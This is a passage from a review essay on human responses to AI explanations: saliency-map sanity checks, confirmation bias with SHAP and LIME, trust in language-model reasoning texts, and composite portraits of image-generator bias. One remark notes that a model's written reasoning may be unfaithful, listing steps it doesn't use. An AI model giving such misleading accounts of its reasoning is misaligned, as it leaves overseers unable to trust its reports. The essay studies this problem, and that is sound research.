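The researchers also tested other formulas. Comparing maps by adding up their pixel-by-pixel differences, instead of using cosine similarity, made the predictions only slightly worse. A likelihood that didn't rise steadily with similarity did no better than ignoring the maps. The results are therefore stronger evidence that people look for a resemblance than that cosine similarity is the right measure of it.

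The main limitation for studying confirmation bias is that the theory predicts group averages. The people who drew the maps were not the people who guessed the labels, so the experiment can't show that any individual compared a map with their own idea of one. The drawing instructions also differed, because people with the true label had to outline the object, while those with the wrong label had to mark what they thought "the robot attended to". The two-label choice and the large share of errors make the task unlike most real uses of AI.

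### Bayesian teaching

If people expect a model to agree with them, a useful explanation should show them when the model disagrees. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tried to choose explanations on this basis. Bayesian teaching uses a simulated learner in place of the viewer. The method searches the model's training photos for examples that would lead the learner to the model's answer, right or wrong, and shows those examples to people. It also makes saliency maps by finding the pixels that lead the learner to that answer.

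In one trial the photo showed a barn, but the model had labelled it a flagpole. Participants had to guess which of the two labels the model had chosen. Those who received explanations saw two example photos of barns and two of flagpoles, all with saliency maps. The map for the original photo highlighted the barn's weathervane more than the building, a clue that the model might be wrong.

The researchers compared 76 people who saw no explanations with 66 who saw examples and maps. Someone who knew every true label and always expected the model to choose it would predict all of the model's correct answers and none of its errors, while someone tossing a coin would predict half of each.

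| | Predicted the model's correct answers | Predicted the model's errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanations | 85% | 33% |
| Selected examples and maps | 79% | 44% |

Even with explanations, people predicted fewer than half of the model's errors. They also predicted errors more often when the model was right (21% of the time, up from 15%), so part of the gain came from general suspicion rather than a better sense of when the model fails. Overall, the share of correct predictions rose from 50% to 55%, but the model had got two-thirds of the photos wrong. If people kept the same success rates with a model that was right 90% of the time, the explanations would reduce the share of correct predictions from 80% to 75%.

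The maps were most useful for spotting errors in familiar categories, while the example photos helped people predict correct answers in unfamiliar ones. This fits the similarity theory, because a person who can't tell a silky terrier from a Yorkshire terrier has little idea which parts of the dog a map should mark.

### Why a plausible map need not be faithful

A viewer who compares a map with their own drawing is judging whether the map is plausible, and the drawing contains no information about whether the map is faithful.

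*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test of saliency maps that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of how they look. The test replaces a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, with random ones and makes the map again. One version randomizes the weights layer by layer, from the last layer to the first. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't depend much on what the trained model learned.

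Some saliency maps hardly changed when researchers randomised parts of the model. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) includes a map in which a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) explains the general problem by comparison with an edge detector, a program that traces outlines. The detector's output looks coherent because it follows the shapes in the photo, but it is unrelated to how a model classifies them.

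Most people asked to mark the important part of a photo of a bird would mark the bird, so a map that outlines the bird would closely match their own drawings. Under the similarity formula, this match would make viewers more confident that the model had recognised a bird, even if the model's weights were random.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the 2018 test was too harsh on some methods and that its results depend on the images and the task. In new tests, each image contained more than one object, but only one determined the label. The maps marked the correct object and looked clearly different from those of a random model, and some methods that had failed the original test now passed. The researchers had designed these images, so they knew which object a correct map should mark. For an ordinary photo and an ordinary model, nobody knows what the correct map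 looks like, so people who find a map convincing can't easily check their impression.

### Researchers who preferred maps that agreed with them

Experts can make the same mistake. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) describe making it themselves when they looked over saliency maps for their own experiment. The maps marked the words in a short passage that had most influenced a language model's answer to a question. The researchers thought a map was good when it marked the words they would have chosen, and were "disappointed and frustrated" when it didn't. They named this habit explanation confirmation bias.

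The experiment compared machine-made maps to highlights made by people. The 136 participants judged whether the answers to eight questions were correct, and half were wrong. The researchers told everyone that an AI system had produced both the answers and the explanations, but for one group, both had come from earlier participants.

On a five-point scale, people rated the human highlights 1.2 points more helpful than maps made with integrated gradients, a common attribution method. The human highlights showed what a person would mark, and could not be faithful to a model because no model had produced the answers they explained.

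The preference did not help participants judge the answers. They were right 72% of the time with human highlights, 81% with integrated gradients and 79% with no explanation, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. People who trusted the AI more tended to do worse, partly because half of the answers were wrong, so anyone inclined to judge an answer correct made more mistakes.

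Pafla and colleagues also report that people rated human highlights above integrated gradients only when the answer was correct, which they take as a sign that people share an idea of which words should matter. They may be right, but the integrated gradients maps were also more scattered and harder to read. A control display that highlighted only the answer in the passage did about as well as the human highlights, so perhaps people just liked being shown where to look, which is reasonable when checking an answer. The researchers' account of their own reaction is more direct evidence of the bias, although it is an anecdote from a team of three.

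### HIVE and the term "confirmation bias"

The term "confirmation bias" may not fit its best-known use in this field. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways of explaining image classifiers in 19 studies, each with 50 online participants. GradCAM and BagNet produce saliency maps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of a photo to patches from training photos. In one task, participants saw a photo and an explanation of the model's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The table shows how often they judged the prediction correct.

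| Method and photos | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GradCAM, birds | 72% | 67% |
| BagNet, birds | 76% | 58% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73% | 54% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66% | 63% |
| GradCAM, everyday objects | 71% | 55% |
| BagNet, everyday objects | 66% | 64% |

In every study people believed most of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, which they describe as a tendency to believe predictions that come with explanations. But confirmation bias means favouring evidence for an existing belief, and the researchers had deliberately kept prior beliefs about the task out of the experiment. They used bird species because few people can tell them apart, and they hid the label names.

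Participants may have had a prior belief about AI, such as that it is usually right. The term "confirmation bias" could then apply, but the researchers didn't measure such beliefs. The results would look the same if participants were deferring to the AI (automation bias) or tended to answer "yes" when unsure.

No group judged the predictions without explanations, so it is also hard to say how much the explanations contributed. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, because the labels were hidden. Other experiments provide evidence that explanations can have this effect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises controlled research in which explanations made people rely more on AI advice without improving the decisions they made with the AI.

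One result from HIVE counts against the similarity theory. If people compare a map with the one they would draw, they should have more confidence in predictions whose maps cover the object in the photo. Kim and colleagues found almost no relationship between confidence and coverage. This may be because participants didn't know the label and so had no particular map in mind.

In a second task, participants saw four possible predictions with an explanation for each and had to pick the correct one, which made it harder to approve of every explanation. With GradCAM and bird photos, people chose correctly 71% of the time when the model had been right and 26% when it had been wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The explanations were apparently more convincing when the model's prediction was correct, but they didn't help people find the right answer when the model was wrong.

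### Training in AI

People with a technical background would explain a model differently from other people, so the theory suggests they also prefer different explanations. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared people with and without a background in AI. Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots made the same moves, but one gave reasons for each move in words, one described its moves without reasons, and one displayed only the numbers it used to choose between actions.

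Both groups trusted the numbers more than the researchers thought justified. Participants with AI training believed they could use the numbers to work out why a robot had failed. They "overly ascribed diagnostic value" to the numbers even when the meaning was unclear, according to a 2021 version of the study quoted in VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021). Participants without training often took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them. In the lecture slides *Explainable AI*, Lahaye (2024) quotes one such participant, who could not understand the robot's output and so "deemed it to be intelligent".

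The similarity theory can explain the engineers' reaction but not the other group's. Engineers work with numbers and might well offer them as an explanation themselves. The other group had no such explanation to compare with the robot's, and seems to have relied on the more general idea that using mathematics is clever.

The numbers were also the most faithful of the three explanations, since the robot chose its moves by comparing them. The participants with AI training were therefore partly right to value them, but they wrongly assumed that faithful numbers are also informative. From scores of 0.8 for "move left" and 0.3 for "wait", a viewer can tell which action the robot chose, but not whether it was avoiding a boulder or the lava. The study compared preferences and comments, so it doesn't show whether either group would have made worse decisions.

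### Reading a model's written reasoning

Written reasoning looks much more like an explanation a person would give, which makes belief projection especially tempting. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning affect later ones. They had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve school maths problems, then deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the deleted one had affected it.

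In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in total. Partway through its reasoning, the model wrote that each sprint is 60 metres. Readers had to choose which of four earlier sentences it had needed in order to write this. The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model went on to consider what to find first. The sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, is a natural but incorrect choice.

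The 80 participants, all with university degrees, chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best scored 48%. Science background, frequent use of AI and familiarity with this kind of text made no significant difference.

Participants often made the same mistakes. On half of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was correct only 40% of the time. With Qwen-3's reasoning they scored 21%, which is below chance and suggests that a shared idea of how the reasoning should work misled them. Belief projection would produce this pattern, although the researchers didn't ask participants which sentence they would have needed themselves.

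The test is narrower than the paper's conclusions. In the sprint problem, deleting the restatement may have had little effect because the model still had the original question. And a sentence like "let me break this down" may affect what the model writes next without affecting its final answer. The results show that people can't predict what a deletion will do to the next step, but people might still judge correctly which facts the answer depends on.

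Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied whether written reasoning helps people judge an answer they can't check. They gave 125 high school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. They split the participants evenly among five displays.

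| Shown with the problem | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Answer and a case for it | 74% | 58% |
| Answer and a case for and against it | 68% | 47% |

The paper's abstract states that reasoning made people accept more answers, correct or not. But in the paper's figures, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more correct answers and no more wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. With 25 people per display, a difference of a few points either way is weak evidence, so the apparent advantage of showing both sides also needs to be tested with more people.

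In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked an AI system's answers using different supporting materials. Explanations from a language model made checking faster without reducing overall accuracy, but people accepted more answers and caught fewer errors. They trusted the explanations no more than the other materials, but had more trust in the AI system that had produced the answers. This suggests that an explanation can raise confidence in a system without seeming especially trustworthy itself.

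Palod and colleagues also asked whether each explanation helped people understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided cases and 57% of the full reasoning. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided cases afterwards, so people more often felt they understood the first model's thinking when they read text it had not produced. Their preference therefore had little to do with faithfulness, though the full reasoning may also be unfaithful, since a model can write down steps it doesn't use.

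Participants accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't. They were less accurate when they found it helpful (56% correct, compared with 67%). They gave both ratings after seeing the answer and the reasoning together, so it is unclear whether persuasive reasoning misled them or whether some decided that the answer looked right and then approved of reasoning that supported it. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to record what people think of an answer before they read the reasoning.

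## Why explanations that agree with people change their beliefs more

To find out whether people learn more from explanations that agree with them, researchers need to know what they believed beforehand. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) reports two experiments in which participants made decisions alone, then with help from an AI system, then alone again. Some participants saw only the system's predictions, while others also saw feature attributions, so a lasting difference between the groups should come from the attributions.

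### The investment game

For the first experiment, Bauer and colleagues recruited 607 people online to play investors. In each round, a participant had 10 units of money and saw ten traits of a borrower, such as patience or competitiveness. Participants could keep the money or invest it. Those who invested ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid them and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study.

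Participants first made 10 investment decisions alone. They then made 20 with an AI prediction of whether each borrower would repay, and some also saw LIME scores as coloured bars. Finally, they went back to the original 10 borrowers and decided alone again. They never learned how their investments turned out. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight participants gave each trait.

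At the start, participants relied most on agreeableness, but LIME showed that this trait hardly affected the model's predictions. The model relied most on competitiveness, which counted against borrowers, and patience, which counted in their favour. Participants already weighted both traits in the same direction as the model. The table shows how the explanations changed the weight participants gave each trait.

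| Trait | Effect on the model's prediction | Change while explanations were visible | Change afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competitiveness | Strong, against the borrower | +240% | +149% |
| Patience | Strong, for the borrower | +95% | +59% |
| Agreeableness | Almost none | −45% | No significant change |

Participants kept relying more on the two traits where the explanations had supported their beliefs, but went back to their old view of agreeableness. Predictions without explanations had no significant lasting effect for any trait.

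This looks like confirmation bias, but only one of the three traits, agreeableness, tests what people do with a contradiction, and the evidence about it was weaker. A very short bar means the model makes little use of agreeableness, but agreeable people could still be more likely to repay, since the model could get the same information from other traits. A participant who no longer had the model's help could therefore sensibly go back to using agreeableness.

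The explanations also made decisions worse. Both groups began with about 60% of their decisions correct. With the AI's help, accuracy rose to 63.1% for people who saw only predictions and fell to 57.5% for those who also saw explanations. The difference remained when they decided without the AI again (62.7% and 56.5%). The main cause was how people treated competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, people who saw explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only predictions. But 77% of the most competitive borrowers repaid, compared with 80% of the others.

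Repayment was so common that someone who invested every time would have been right almost 80% of the time, more often than the participants or the AI system (69%). Anything that made people warier would therefore have reduced their accuracy. The result shows that an explanation can strengthen a mistaken belief, but how much accuracy people lost depends on this particular game.

### How much property experts took from an explanation

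The second experiment measured beliefs directly. The 153 participants worked in the German property industry and had almost 14 years' experience on average. They estimated the price per square metre of flats in Frankfurt and Cologne, where the average was 9,600 euros. The flats differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green party voters in the district.

For each of four flats, the experts used sliders to set how much each of these features raised or lowered the price, by up to 2,500 euros. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Next, they priced eight other flats with no help, with AI predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values in euros. Then they set the sliders for the first four flats again. The experts who had seen SHAP values changed their settings by 299 euros on average. The other two groups changed theirs by about 165 euros, which suggests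 that much of the SHAP group's change was inconsistency.

Bauer and colleagues treated each later belief as a mixture of the prior belief and the explanation. In simplified form, their regression for the experts who saw SHAP values is:

later belief = a × prior belief + b × SHAP value + c × SHAP value × agreement

Agreement is 1 if the expert's prior belief and the average SHAP value have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. The weight on the explanation is therefore b when it contradicts the expert and b + c when it agrees. The full regression also adjusts for differences between experts and between flats, and includes a separate constant for agreement, which was not reliably different from zero.

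| Confidence in the prior belief | Weight on prior belief | Weight on contradicting explanation | Weight on agreeing explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (1 to 3) | 0.483 | 0.344 | 0.451 |
| High (4 or 5) | 0.496 | 0.145 | 0.446 |

Suppose the SHAP value for a feature is 600 euros. This value shifts a confident expert's later belief by 0.145 × 600 = 87 euros if it contradicts their prior belief, and by 0.446 × 600 = 268 euros if it agrees. For an expert with low confidence, the shifts are 206 and 271 euros, and the difference is not statistically significant.

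The agreeing explanation had almost the same effect whether or not experts were confident. Confidence mattered when the explanation contradicted them, so these experts seem to have resisted evidence against their view rather than given extra weight to evidence for it. But the result for confident experts is based on 222 judgements from at most 59 people. Given the reported margins of error, there is a fair chance that the two groups didn't differ in how unevenly they responded to agreeing and contradicting explanations.

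### What the 87 and 268 euros measure

These figures compare seeing a SHAP value of 600 euros with seeing one of zero, so they don't measure how much people changed their minds. Suppose two confident experts both see a value of 600 euros. One first believed that the feature adds 400 euros, and the other that it subtracts 400. Ignoring the constant and the adjustments, the formula gives later beliefs of 466 and −111 euros. The expert whom the explanation contradicted moved by 289 euros, while the one it agreed with moved by only 66.

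The contradicted expert moved more because she started much further from the explanation. If she had given it the same weight as the other expert, she would have ended at 69 euros and accepted that the feature raises prices. In this experiment, people gave more weight to explanations that agreed with them, but those explanations did not necessarily change their beliefs more.

Defining agreement by matching signs is also crude. By this definition, an expert who thinks a balcony adds 50 euros agrees with a SHAP value of 2,000 but disagrees with one of −50. Bauer and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter definition that required the explanation to be closer to the prior belief than zero or the nearer end of the slider was. They report that their main findings held.

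A harder problem is that the asymmetry could partly come from how people use sliders. An expert might be certain that balconies raise prices but have only a vague idea of the amount, and so choose 1,500 euros the first time and 700 the second, which is consistent in direction but not in size. In the regression, later beliefs rise in proportion to prior ones, so the effect of this consistency can show up in the agreement term instead, because that term also depends on the direction of the prior belief. Confident experts are probably the surest about direction.

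The published test used only the experts who saw explanations. The experts who saw none could serve as a control. If the same regression showed an asymmetry among them, reading SHAP values could not have caused it.

### Applying an explanation in the wrong city

At the end, each expert priced one flat in Chemnitz, a mid-sized eastern German city with a very different housing market. The model had no data from Chemnitz. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the SHAP values had added about 652 euros for a high share of Green voters and subtracted about 613 for a low one. The table shows the average estimates for Chemnitz in euros per square metre.

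| Earlier help | Few Green voters | Many Green voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4,752 | 5,231 |
| Predictions | 5,141 | 4,600 |
| Predictions and SHAP values | 3,140 | 6,092 |

The experts who had seen SHAP values gave estimates that differed by 2,952 euros between the two kinds of district, more than twice the difference they had seen for the larger and more expensive cities. Their estimates were no less accurate overall than those of the other groups. The evidence is stronger for districts with few Green voters than for those with many, and each average comes from at most a few dozen people.

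SHAP values describe a model, but the experts apparently treated them as facts about housing. Bauer and colleagues worry about the same mistake in hiring. If an explanation shows that a model counts being female against an applicant, a recruiter who already thinks women are less productive may take this as support and apply the belief to other jobs. They didn't test this, and the beliefs in the property experiment were much less emotive.

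### When distrust is reasonable

Bauer and colleagues argue that a person following Bayes's rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it matched their beliefs. That is true if the person already knows how reliable the system is. Someone who is unsure can reasonably trust the system less after seeing a surprising figure, as in the auditor example.

Suppose an expert believes that a feature adds 400 euros, with a standard deviation (a measure of how uncertain they are) of 300 euros. The expert thinks the system is equally likely to be good or useless. A good system's figures also have a standard deviation of 300 euros around the truth, while a useless one produces random numbers between −2,500 and 2,500. If the system shows 600 euros, then by Bayes's rule the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 81%, and the expert should move their estimate 40% of the way toward the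 system's figure.

An expert who starts at −400 euros with the same certainty should instead lower their estimate of the chance that the system is good to 23% and close only 11% of the gap. The table also includes two less certain experts, whose beliefs have a standard deviation of 800 euros.

| Expert | Chance the system is good, after agreement | Gap closed | Chance the system is good, after contradiction | Gap closed |
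| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | 81% | 40% | 23% | 11% |
| Unsure | 69% | 61% | 54% | 47% |

The inputs are invented, but the results resemble those of the property experiment. Confident experts there gave a weight of 0.446 to explanations that agreed with them and 0.145 to explanations that contradicted them, and the difference was much smaller for unsure experts. Bauer and colleagues see the role of confidence as further evidence of confirmation bias, but people who reason well about an unfamiliar system would show the same pattern.

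Among theoretical papers, *Conservative Updating* (2021) models confirmation bias as giving more weight to the prior belief when news contradicts it, and suggests that people may be more sceptical of unfamiliar sources. According to *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), limited trust can produce confirmatory updating even if a person's rule for how much to trust a source doesn't depend on what they already believe. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) argues that the pattern in the capital punishment experiment is consistent with Bayes's rule and so "cannot be viewed as irrational". That conclusion is too strong, because bad reasoning can produce the same pattern.

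The property experiment doesn't show which kind of reasoning its participants used. The experts received no feedback on the system's accuracy. The main test of asymmetry doesn't use their answers to questions about how much they trusted the system, and one overall rating could miss that an expert trusted it on location but doubted it on balconies. In the investment game, people expected the AI to be right about 71% of the time whether or not they had seen explanations, which suggests that explanations didn't change trust much on average. But trust may have risen among people whose beliefs the explanations supported and fallen among others.

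Research on advice between people provides some evidence that distrust does not fully explain why agreement changes beliefs more. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which people could change a bet after seeing a partner's judgement. People considered how strongly the partner agreed with them, but not how strongly the partner disagreed. Someone who partly trusts a partner should respond at least a little to how sure the partner is, whether the partner agrees or disagrees.

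### Confidence after agreement and contradiction

In the self-diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, participants gained much more confidence from agreement than they lost from contradiction. But they could switch to the diagnosis the system recommended, so contradiction didn't have to lower their confidence as much. Suppose a participant gives their first diagnosis a 60% chance and the other two 20% each, and thinks the system recommends the right diagnosis 70% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time. If it agrees with them, their confidence should rise to 88%. If it recommends another diagnosis, their first choice should fall to 35% and the recommended one should rise to 54%. They should then switch and report 54% confidence, only 6 points less than before.

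A large rise in confidence after agreement and a small fall after contradiction can therefore come from sound reasoning. Participants who switched were slightly more confident in their new diagnosis than in their old one (by 0.24 points). The imbalance among those who kept their diagnosis is harder to explain this way, but they probably trusted the system least, and the researchers didn't measure trust.

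### Faster decisions when a tool agrees

Some researchers look for confirmation bias in how quickly people decide. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) asked 23 clinicians whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients with both cancer and COVID-19. For the first five patients, the clinicians saw a risk score and a recommendation from an AI tool. For the other five, they also saw SHAP bars and a chart of earlier patients.

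With explanations, clinicians took a median of 38 seconds to make decisions that matched the tool's recommendation and 84 seconds to make decisions that went against it. Without explanations, the medians were 48 and 61 seconds. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that explanations reassured clinicians who already agreed with the tool, and so increased the risk of confirmation bias.

The clinicians also had more practice by the time they saw explanations, because everyone judged the patients in the same order. Practice alone could have reduced the time from 48 to 38 seconds, and the increase from 61 to 84 was not statistically significant. More importantly, the researchers didn't record what clinicians thought before they saw the recommendation, so a clinician who changed their mind and discharged a patient because of the recommendation counted as agreeing with it.

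The tool wrongly recommended discharge for two of the patients. Fifteen clinicians followed the recommendation that came without an explanation, and 11 followed the one that came with an explanation. This comparison is weak evidence because it involves two different patients, but it doesn't suggest that explanations made clinicians less careful.

Participants in the self-diagnosis experiment also took longer after a contradiction, averaging 6.0 seconds compared with 2.7 after agreement. This delay alone doesn't show bias, because reconsidering a decision takes time even when a person does it fairly. An experiment with pathologists, which Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also describe, gives more direct evidence of harm because it recorded first estimates. When AI advice repeated a pathologist's own mistaken estimate of how much of a sample was tumour, it reinforced the mistake. Time pressure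 weakened this effect, although one might expect hurried people to accept welcome advice more readily.

### Explanations that conflict with each other

If people pick out the evidence that supports their view, showing them evidence for both sides should leave everyone more convinced of what they already believed. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, tested this idea with 213 people, who judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. All participants except a control group judged each claim, read explanations written by the language model GPT-4o, and judged the claim again. One kind of explanation discussed the claim's wording, and the other discussed who had made the claim and where. Some participants saw one kind, some saw both kinds agreeing, and some saw both kinds conflicting.

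Participants were right 85% of the time with two agreeing explanations, 61% with two conflicting ones and 58% with none. Either kind of explanation alone raised accuracy to over 70%, yet participants rated the conflicting pair as more useful. Gong and colleagues suspected that participants liked the conflicting pair because one of the two explanations always supported their first judgement.

If so, these participants should have been especially likely to keep their first judgement and grow more confident in it. The researchers found no strong evidence of this. Most people in every group kept their judgements, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they changed them. Among people who kept their judgement, confidence rose more after two explanations that agreed with each other than after two that conflicted. The agreeing explanations would usually have supported the judgement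 these people kept, so the result fits the idea that agreement builds confidence. It could also be a sensible response to having two supporting reasons instead of one.

People may still be prone to confirmation bias despite this result, because averages can hide differences between them. In a second experiment, some participants said the explanations had reinforced what they already thought, while others said they had changed their minds or become less sure. It is also reasonable to keep a judgement when the explanations cancel out.

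In preliminary results from *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions* (Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues, 2025), confirmation bias persisted in people's overall beliefs, and neither working with an AI system nor guidance on how to prompt it changed the bias significantly. Either could still have a modest benefit or harm that the unfinished study did not detect.

### First impressions of an AI system

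People can also form a prior belief during an experiment, from their first few minutes with a system. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, gave students a tool for searching cooking videos and asked them to check whether kitchen staff followed certain rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The tool recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. All 110 students in the analysis checked the same rules, but some saw the tool's strengths first and others saw its weaknesses first.

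Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules, apparently because they trusted the search results too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at. Explanations had no significant effect on either result. They made students more confident about predicting the tool's output, but students were right about 60% of the time with or without them, compared with 50% from guessing.

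Reasonable distrust doesn't easily justify this, because both groups had worked through the same rules by the end, and people who weighed all their experience equally should have reached similar conclusions. However, the students chose their own searches, and those who started with the tool's weaknesses reported using the explanations less. They may therefore have seen different evidence rather than weighed the same evidence differently.

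*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photos with a box that supposedly showed which part had led an AI system to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, everyone saw the same photos, but the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% halfway through, fell from 80% to 40%, or stayed at 60%, depending on their group.

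The order made little difference. When the AI's box was wrong and the face was hard to find, the boxes of participants who had seen many early errors overlapped the AI's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups. The groups rated the system's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically. In the second experiment, participants completed two sessions and believed that the researchers had updated the system in between. The system's accuracy in the first session had no significant effect on how much people trusted it or agreed with it in the second.

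Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a system has changed. First impressions may also have had little effect because participants could usually see the face for themselves. Order affected their agreement with the system only on the difficult photos, where they had less information to judge by. The students in Nourani and colleagues' study depended more on their tool because checking its answers meant watching the videos.

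## What composite portraits and tables tell people about AI bias

Most of the explanations in these experiments concerned a decision about a single case, such as one borrower or one diagnosis. AI bias is a pattern across many outputs, so someone has to condense hundreds or thousands of them before the public can see the pattern. Composite portraits and summary tables both do this, but they discard different information. *GLEaN*, published in April 2026 by Bochu Ding, Brinnae Bent and Augustus Wendell of Duke University, compares the two by showing some people portraits and others a table, both made from the same generated pictures.

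### How GLEaN makes a portrait

The researchers wrote 40 short prompts, such as "a doctor", "a refugee" and "a felon", which don't mention gender or race. For each prompt, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an image generator from 2023, produced more than 1,000 pictures. The pictures then went through four steps:

1. Software marks 468 points on each face. The researchers discard any picture in which it finds no face.
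2. A filter removes faces that are turned to the side or tilted. The tip of the nose has to be close to the midpoint between the eyes, and the line between the eyes can slope by no more than about 18 degrees.
3. The program rotates each remaining picture until the eyes are level, resizes it until they are 120 pixels apart, and moves it so that the left eye is always at the same point on a square canvas.
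4. At each point on the canvas, the program takes the median of the red values across all the pictures, then does the same for green and blue. These medians form the portrait.

The median is the middle value when the values are sorted. Suppose five pictures have brightness values of 60, 62, 65, 190 and 200 at the same point. The mean is about 115, a grey that appears in none of them, while the median is 65. Portraits made from medians therefore look sharper than those made from means, and a few odd pictures hardly affect them.

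Human choices also affect the result. Clip art dominated the first pictures of "a receptionist", so the researchers removed everything that didn't look like a photograph. They acknowledge that this filter could introduce its own bias. If SDXL distorts the faces of one group more often, the filter will reject more of that group's pictures.

Software classified 34 of the 40 finished portraits as men. Portraits of criminals and of marginalised people, such as refugees, had darker skin than the rest, and portraits of white-collar workers had lighter skin.

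### What a median leaves out

A median usually follows the majority, so a portrait can't show how large the majority was. The researchers also classified the individual pictures, and their figures show this limitation.

| Prompt | Pictures classified as women | Portrait classified as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gang member | 2% | Man |
| Activist | 43% | Man |
| Welfare recipient | 56% | Man |
| Volunteer | 58% | Man |
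| Pharmacist | 61% | Woman |
| Elite | 63% | Woman |
| Nurse | 95% | Woman |

The portraits of the gang member and the activist both count as men, although women were almost absent from one set of pictures and made up 43% of the other. Across all 40 prompts, women appeared in an average of 24% of the pictures but only 15% of the portraits. The portraits therefore exaggerate SDXL's tendency to draw men.

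"Volunteer" and "welfare recipient" are odder, because most of the pictures showed women, yet the portraits were classified as men. This can happen because a median can leave out a feature that most of the women have if fewer than half of all the pictures show it. Suppose 58 of 100 pictures show women, and three-quarters of the women, but none of the men, have hair covering a certain spot beside the jaw. Hair then covers that spot in only about 44 pictures, so the median shows the background there.

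The mismatch could also come from the software. The researchers used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, for the individual pictures and a different program for the portraits (OpenFace according to the paper, DeepFace according to its supplement). Both percentages are close enough to half that modest errors by CLIP could have turned a male majority into a female one. A person might also see the two portraits as women. So although a median certainly loses information, these two portraits may not misrepresent the majority.

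Blending preserves skin tone better. On the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), every portrait was within 0.6 points of the average for its pictures. But an average hides variation. A set of faces that all have tone 6 has the same average as a set split evenly between tones 3 and 9. The researchers' table gives only the average skin tone, so it hides this variation just as the portraits do.

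Comparing portraits can also make two traits look connected because of the choice of prompts. The researchers report that software was more likely to classify darker portraits as angry. But 10 of the 12 darkest portraits were of criminals or marginalised people, and portraits in those two groups had an average anger score of 46%. Among the other 28 portraits, the average was 3% for the darker ones (tones 7 and 8) and 7% for the lighter ones. SDXL gave prisoners and refugees both darker skin and angrier faces, but these figures don't show that it made dark-skinned people look angrier than lighter-skinned people in the same role.

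### Averaging the faces that software gets wrong

Psychologists had already used averaged faces to study human stereotypes. In *Face the Facts*, Owens, Freiburger and colleagues (2024) applied the technique to software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They ran 1,492 photographs of real people through four such systems, then separately averaged the faces that each system had labelled correctly and those it had labelled wrongly. Unlike the GLEaN researchers, they warped the faces so that 106 points lined up before averaging.

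In one experiment, 228 people judged two systems, supposedly from different companies. For one system, they saw counts of the faces it had labelled correctly and wrongly: 164 and 16 for Black women, and 145 and 6 for Black men. For the other, they saw an average face for each of these four groups. Both displays came from the same results. On a scale from 1 (very biased) to 7 (very unbiased), people rated the system 4.04 when they saw numbers and 3.87 when they saw faces, but the difference was not significant. In a second experiment with 223 Black participants, the difference was larger (4.09 and 3.61).

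Owens and colleagues conclude that average faces communicate bias at least as strongly as statistics, but the two displays contain different information. A reader can work out from the statistics that the system mislabelled 8.9% of the Black women and 4.0% of the Black men. The faces don't show error rates, because each group gets one face whether it contains 6 photographs or 164.

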